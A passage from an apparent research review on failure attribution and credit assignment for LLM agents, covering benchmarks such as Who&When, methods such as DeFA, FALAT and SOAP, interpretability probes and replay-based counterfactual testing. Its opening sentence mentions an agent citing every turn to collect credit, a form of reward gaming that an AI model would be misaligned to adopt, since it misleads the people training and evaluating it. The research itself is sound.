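The comparison across runs guards against an agent that cites every turn to collect credit. The last rule can still penalize a good search that happened to come before two failures. The method also assumes that each turn contributes to the result independently.

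On BrowseComp-Plus, Self-Credit raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 36.2 points. The best rival method, from a set that included GRPO and GiGPO, scored 5.6 points lower than Self-Credit, so most of the gain did not depend on how Self-Credit divides credit. With the 8-billion-parameter model, Self-Credit led by 8.5 points. The test set has only 83 questions, so these leads amount to about five and seven questions. Self-Credit also led by 4.9 points on GAIA and 4.7 on xbench-DeepSearch, which makes it more likely that the advantage is real.

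Larger tests are rare partly because training takes so much computing time. *Tev* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model with rewards for partial progress on tasks of up to 64 tool calls. Each update used 192 attempts, 24 at each of eight tasks, and training took about four days on four nodes of Nvidia B200 processors. Five training runs, enough to estimate roughly how much the results vary by chance, would take about 20 days on the same hardware.

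## Finding the step that caused a failure

Training can tolerate some wrongly credited steps because it averages over many runs, but a developer repairing an agent after a single failed run needs to know which step to fix. Researchers call the task of finding that step failure attribution, and they usually use a language model to identify the step from the trajectory.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films appearing in two rankings. One agent retrieved the right table at step 12. Another compared the rankings at step 16 and left out *Demon Slayer*, so at step 19 the team answered five instead of six. The failure first becomes visible at step 19, but the step to fix is 16. The step to fix may also differ from the first error in the run. If an agent had begun with a badly worded search and then corrected it, that error would have come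 first and done no harm.

### What makes an error decisive

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error by an imagined correction. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the run after someone replaces the mistaken action at step $t$ with a correct one. Step $t$ qualifies if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0$$

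and the decisive error is the earliest step that qualifies. Everything before step $t$ stays the same. What happens after it is harder to settle.

Suppose an agent running the shop mistakenly cancels its trading licence on day 2 and its lease on day 3. Either mistake alone would close the shop. If the later steps stay as recorded, correcting one mistake leaves the other in place, and the shop still closes. Neither step therefore qualifies as a decisive error, so the run has none even though it contains two fatal mistakes.

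Zhang and colleagues avoid this result by correcting the later actions too. Correcting day 2 then also prevents the mistake on day 3, so day 2 is decisive. But if the rule is applied literally, the first mistake is decisive in every run that could have succeeded, even if that mistake was harmless, because the rule also corrects every later mistake.

A third option is to let the same agent continue from the corrected step. If it cancels the lease in 80 per cent of these runs, correcting day 2 raises the chance of success from zero to at most 20 per cent.

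*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest set of corrections that would recover the right result. This handles the shop example better, since the set can contain both days, although the paper's experiments mostly assume a single step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the point where failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through, the paper attributes the failure to the second agent. Two careful annotators can therefore label the same run differently if they follow different rules.

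### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When from 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles take turns. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, which have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted system, and have up to 130 steps.

Three experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels and discussed those until they agreed. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run.

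The team then tested three ways of prompting GPT-4o to find the same step:

- All at once: the model reads the complete run and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the run contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step remains.

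The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model also had the right answer to the original task.

| Method | Agent, algorithm-generated | Step, algorithm-generated | Agent, hand-crafted | Step, hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 54.3 | 12.5 | 55.2 | 5.3 |
| Step by step | 35.2 | 25.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 |
| Binary search | 44.1 | 24.0 | 51.7 | 6.9 |

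Of the three methods, having the judge read the whole run was best for finding the agent that caused the failure, but on short runs it was worse than chance for finding the step. The agent is easier to identify because it may act many times, so a judge can name the right agent while blaming the wrong action. On the longest runs, step accuracy was close to zero with all three methods.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, add baselines that are harder to beat than random choice. Always naming the last step is correct for 12 per cent of the hand-crafted runs, which is better than all three methods. Always naming the first step is correct for 16 per cent of the algorithm-generated runs.

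### Better methods and better models

FALAT tries to separate the source of an error from the steps that passed it on. A model first writes down how the task should go, without seeing the intermediate steps, so that the agents' reasoning does not mislead it. It then summarises the run, picks out suspicious steps and labels how they relate, such as whether a later step builds on an earlier one, corrects it or introduces a new error. For each of the three most suspicious steps, the model judges whether correcting it would have led to the right answer. Finally, it compares the step it chose with the neighbouring steps.

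DeFA also traces how information moves through a run. It draws a graph of which steps used which earlier results, then a second graph of how suspected errors spread. With GLM-5.2, it found the step that caused the failure in 52.7 per cent of 184 runs, compared with 17.9 per cent when the same model read the whole run at once. When Deng and colleagues kept the same candidate steps but removed the links showing how errors spread, accuracy fell to 40.2 per cent. On runs of 33 steps or more, the full method was right only 17.2 per cent of the time.

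Models have improved as much as the methods. The table combines the results of Rafi and colleagues with those of two studies from October 2026. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results from prompting recent commercial models directly. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOAP, which scores steps from a model's internal activations.

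| Method and model | Step accuracy, algorithm-generated (%) | Step accuracy, hand-crafted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.8 | 18.9 |
| FALAT, MiniMax 2.5 | 46.0 | 25.9 |
| FALAT, DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.0 | 29.1 |
| SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6 | 34.5 |
| Direct prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8 | 25.0 |
| Direct prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4 | 35.7 |
| Direct prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0 | 39.3 |
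| Direct prompt, Claude Opus 5 | 50.8 | 35.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best single model in FALAT's comparison, and FALAT's two best scores, 46.0 and 29.1 per cent, come from different models. GPT-5.6 Terra beat both scores with a plain prompt. The scores from the two October studies cover only about half the benchmark, and Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differ by only one of the 28 hand-crafted runs. Still, the best models now find the step that caused the failure in about half the short runs and over a third of the longer ones.

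Some of the remaining errors come from incomplete records. Who&When contains what each agent wrote but not the full input it received, and Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 per cent of its failures from the outputs alone. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs and includes the inputs, tool logs and system settings. Removing the inputs and settings made the record shorter but lowered a search agent's step accuracy from 30 to 17 per cent. With full traces, letting the judge re-run parts of the system raised accuracy by three points.

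### Why models miss the step

An error often looks less suspicious than its consequences. In one Who&When run, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12, lands on an irrelevant page, and spends the next steps trying to recover. A judge that scores each step separately may pick one of the failed recoveries as the cause of the failure. To counter this, SOAP uses the model's attention patterns to estimate which earlier steps each later step relied on, then passes some of the later step's suspicion back to them.

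Zheng and colleagues tested whether a model that names the wrong step still contains information about the right one. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise the labelled step. With Qwen 7B, the probe found the step in 47.6 per cent of the algorithm-generated runs, compared with 14.3 per cent for the best of three prompts.

They then looked for the parts of the model responsible. Some attention heads, which they call locators, concentrate on the failing step as the model is about to answer. Other heads, called writers, have the most influence on which step number the model outputs. They hypothesized that the two groups are poorly connected. To test this, they took a vote among up to five locators and added a signal for the winning step to the writers. Step accuracy was higher than with the best prompt in all 14 combinations of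 model and dataset, and it reached 30.2 per cent for Qwen 7B on algorithm-generated runs.

This is good evidence that models sometimes locate the faulty step internally but fail to name it. However, the probes were trained on labelled runs, so they may have learned where labels tend to fall as well as what an error looks like. The largest model examined this way had 7 billion parameters. The best commercial models score higher with a prompt than any of the probes did, but it is unknown whether these models have the same weakness. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Li et al., 2026) derives another internal signal by estimating each step's advantage from how reinforcement learning changed the probability of the action.

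### Are the labels right?

All these scores measure agreement with a label. When Chen and colleagues' annotators worked independently, their agreement on which step caused the failure was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

Some failures may have no single step that caused them. Naagarajan and Streif studied agents serving simulated customers of an airline and a shop, where software can check after each action whether the goal is still reachable. Only 66 of 596 failures contained an action that put the goal out of reach. In most of the others the agent gave up, and by convention the point where it gave up is labelled as the decisive step. On one set of these runs, always naming the last step matched the label 96 per cent of the time. The share of failures with a verifiable decisive step was much higher elsewhere, reaching 87 per cent for GPT-4.1 on a telecoms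 benchmark, so a high score for finding the step can mean different things on different benchmarks.

One way to get more reliable labels is to insert errors deliberately, so that the cause of each failure is known. *ReCast* (2026) describes *Who&When Pro* as a set of 12,326 runs made by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if it failed. DeFA found the step with the inserted error in 80.3 per cent of a sample of 300 runs. However, inserted errors may be easier to find than the errors agents make themselves.

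In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked judges' labels on natural failures by replay. They took 47 failed attempts by a Qwen agent to fix software bugs, restored the environment at many points in each run, and let the agent continue repeatedly from each point. The share of continuations that succeeded estimates the agent's chance of success from that point, so a step that ruined the run should lower that share.

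Four judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, read the same runs. The measured chance of success did not fall at 66 per cent of the steps they named as the cause of failure. Only 7 of their 188 answers matched the step with the largest drop. A human annotator was not clearly better, since the chance of success did not fall at 5 of the 10 human-labelled steps tested.

The measurements are noisy. Most labels had 16 continuations on each side, so the difference has a standard error of up to 18 percentage points. In simulations, the full procedure found the exact step of the largest drop only 28 per cent of the time. Even a perfect judge would therefore often have missed the measured step, but probably less than 96 per cent of the time.

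A more basic objection is that a drop in the chance of success is not the same as a decisive error. Suppose an agent opens the wrong file in 95 per cent of its runs and succeeds whenever it opens the right one. Its chance of success is 5 per cent before the choice and zero after the wrong one, a drop of only 5 points. Yet correcting the choice would turn certain failure into certain success, so a judge who named that step would be right by Zhang and colleagues' definition. Shen and colleagues chose tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts. This makes such habitual errors less likely to dominate but does not rule them out.

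In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over several steps. The shop's policy B fails in the same way, because correcting any one of its ten high-price days would recover only a tenth of the loss.

### Replaying a corrected step

To test the counterfactual claim itself, an evaluator has to make the correction and run the agent:

1. Restore the environment to its state just before the suspected step.
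2. Replace the action with a correct one and let the same agent continue, several times.
3. Continue equally often from the same state without the correction.
4. Compare the success rates.

If 16 of 20 corrected runs succeed and 6 of 20 uncorrected ones do, the correction raises the success rate by about 50 percentage points. Without the uncorrected runs, the evaluator might credit the correction with six successes that would have happened anyway. Replay can also expose the shop's double mistake, because correcting both days works, while correcting only one mostly fails. However, searching for such pairs takes many replays, since a 50-step run contains 1,225 pairs of steps.

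Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that claims about what in an agent's history caused its behaviour need to be tested by rerunning the agent with that history changed, because a transcript cannot separate a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. They also found that replays can be consistent but inaccurate. In a simulation where tools failed at random 20 per cent of the time, restored copies of a saved state always agreed with one another but differed from the original run in 20 of 24 cases. The software had not saved its place in the sequence of random numbers, and saving it fixed the problem. The practical damage is uncertain, because the final results were the same throughout and the test involved no language model, but the finding is a good reason to compare a replay with the original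 run before trusting it.

Where replay is possible, it tests a cause better than a judge's opinion does. The opinion costs far less, but Shen and colleagues found that starting the search from GPT-6.1 Sol's label only reduced the number of continuations per run from 276 to 255. Replay is not always possible, however. They could reconstruct only 74 per cent of the runs they tried, and nobody can return a real shop's customers to their state on day 2.

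### What a wrong attribution does to a learning loop

A judge that reads policy B's accounts may identify day 11, when takings fell, as the point of failure. The optimizer then changes the prices from day 11 onwards but keeps the earlier high prices that drove customers away. The new version has an extra rule in its code and fails for the same reason.

The harm from blaming the wrong step depends on what the resulting fix does. Suppose a fix at the right step raises the success rate by 4 points and one at the wrong step lowers it by 2. An average update then gains 1 point if half the attributions are right, but loses about 1 point at the 17 per cent accuracy DeFA had on long runs. In practice, blaming a nearby step may still lead to a useful fix, and testing each revision before keeping it would prevent most of the harm, though some updates would still be wasted.

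Diagnoses of the same failure can also vary from call to call. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026), two Claude models analysed a failure caused by an out-of-date company filing, in twelve calls. Seven calls recommended changing the prompt, and others recommended changing the system's architecture, its orchestration or a tool's description. A loop that acted on a single call could have made any of these changes.

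Better diagnoses seem to help. When Deng and colleagues used DeFA to analyse failures in a loop that writes instructions for spreadsheet tasks, test accuracy rose by 6 to 15 points across four comparisons. Each test had only 100 tasks, so the smaller gains could be due to chance, but accuracy rose in all four comparisons. DeFA supplies explanations along with the step, and these may account for part of the improvement.

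Pooling diagnoses from many runs is safer than acting on one, provided the errors are not all of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods correctly identified the agent most often at fault in the hand-crafted system, despite poor results on single runs. But in Shen and colleagues' study, 31 per cent of the judges' labels fell on edits to the code, compared with 6 per cent of the largest drops. The agent had usually gone wrong earlier, while reading files and forming an idea of the bug. Pooling those labels would direct improvements towards how the agent edits code, and adding more runs would make the mistaken diagnosis look more certain.
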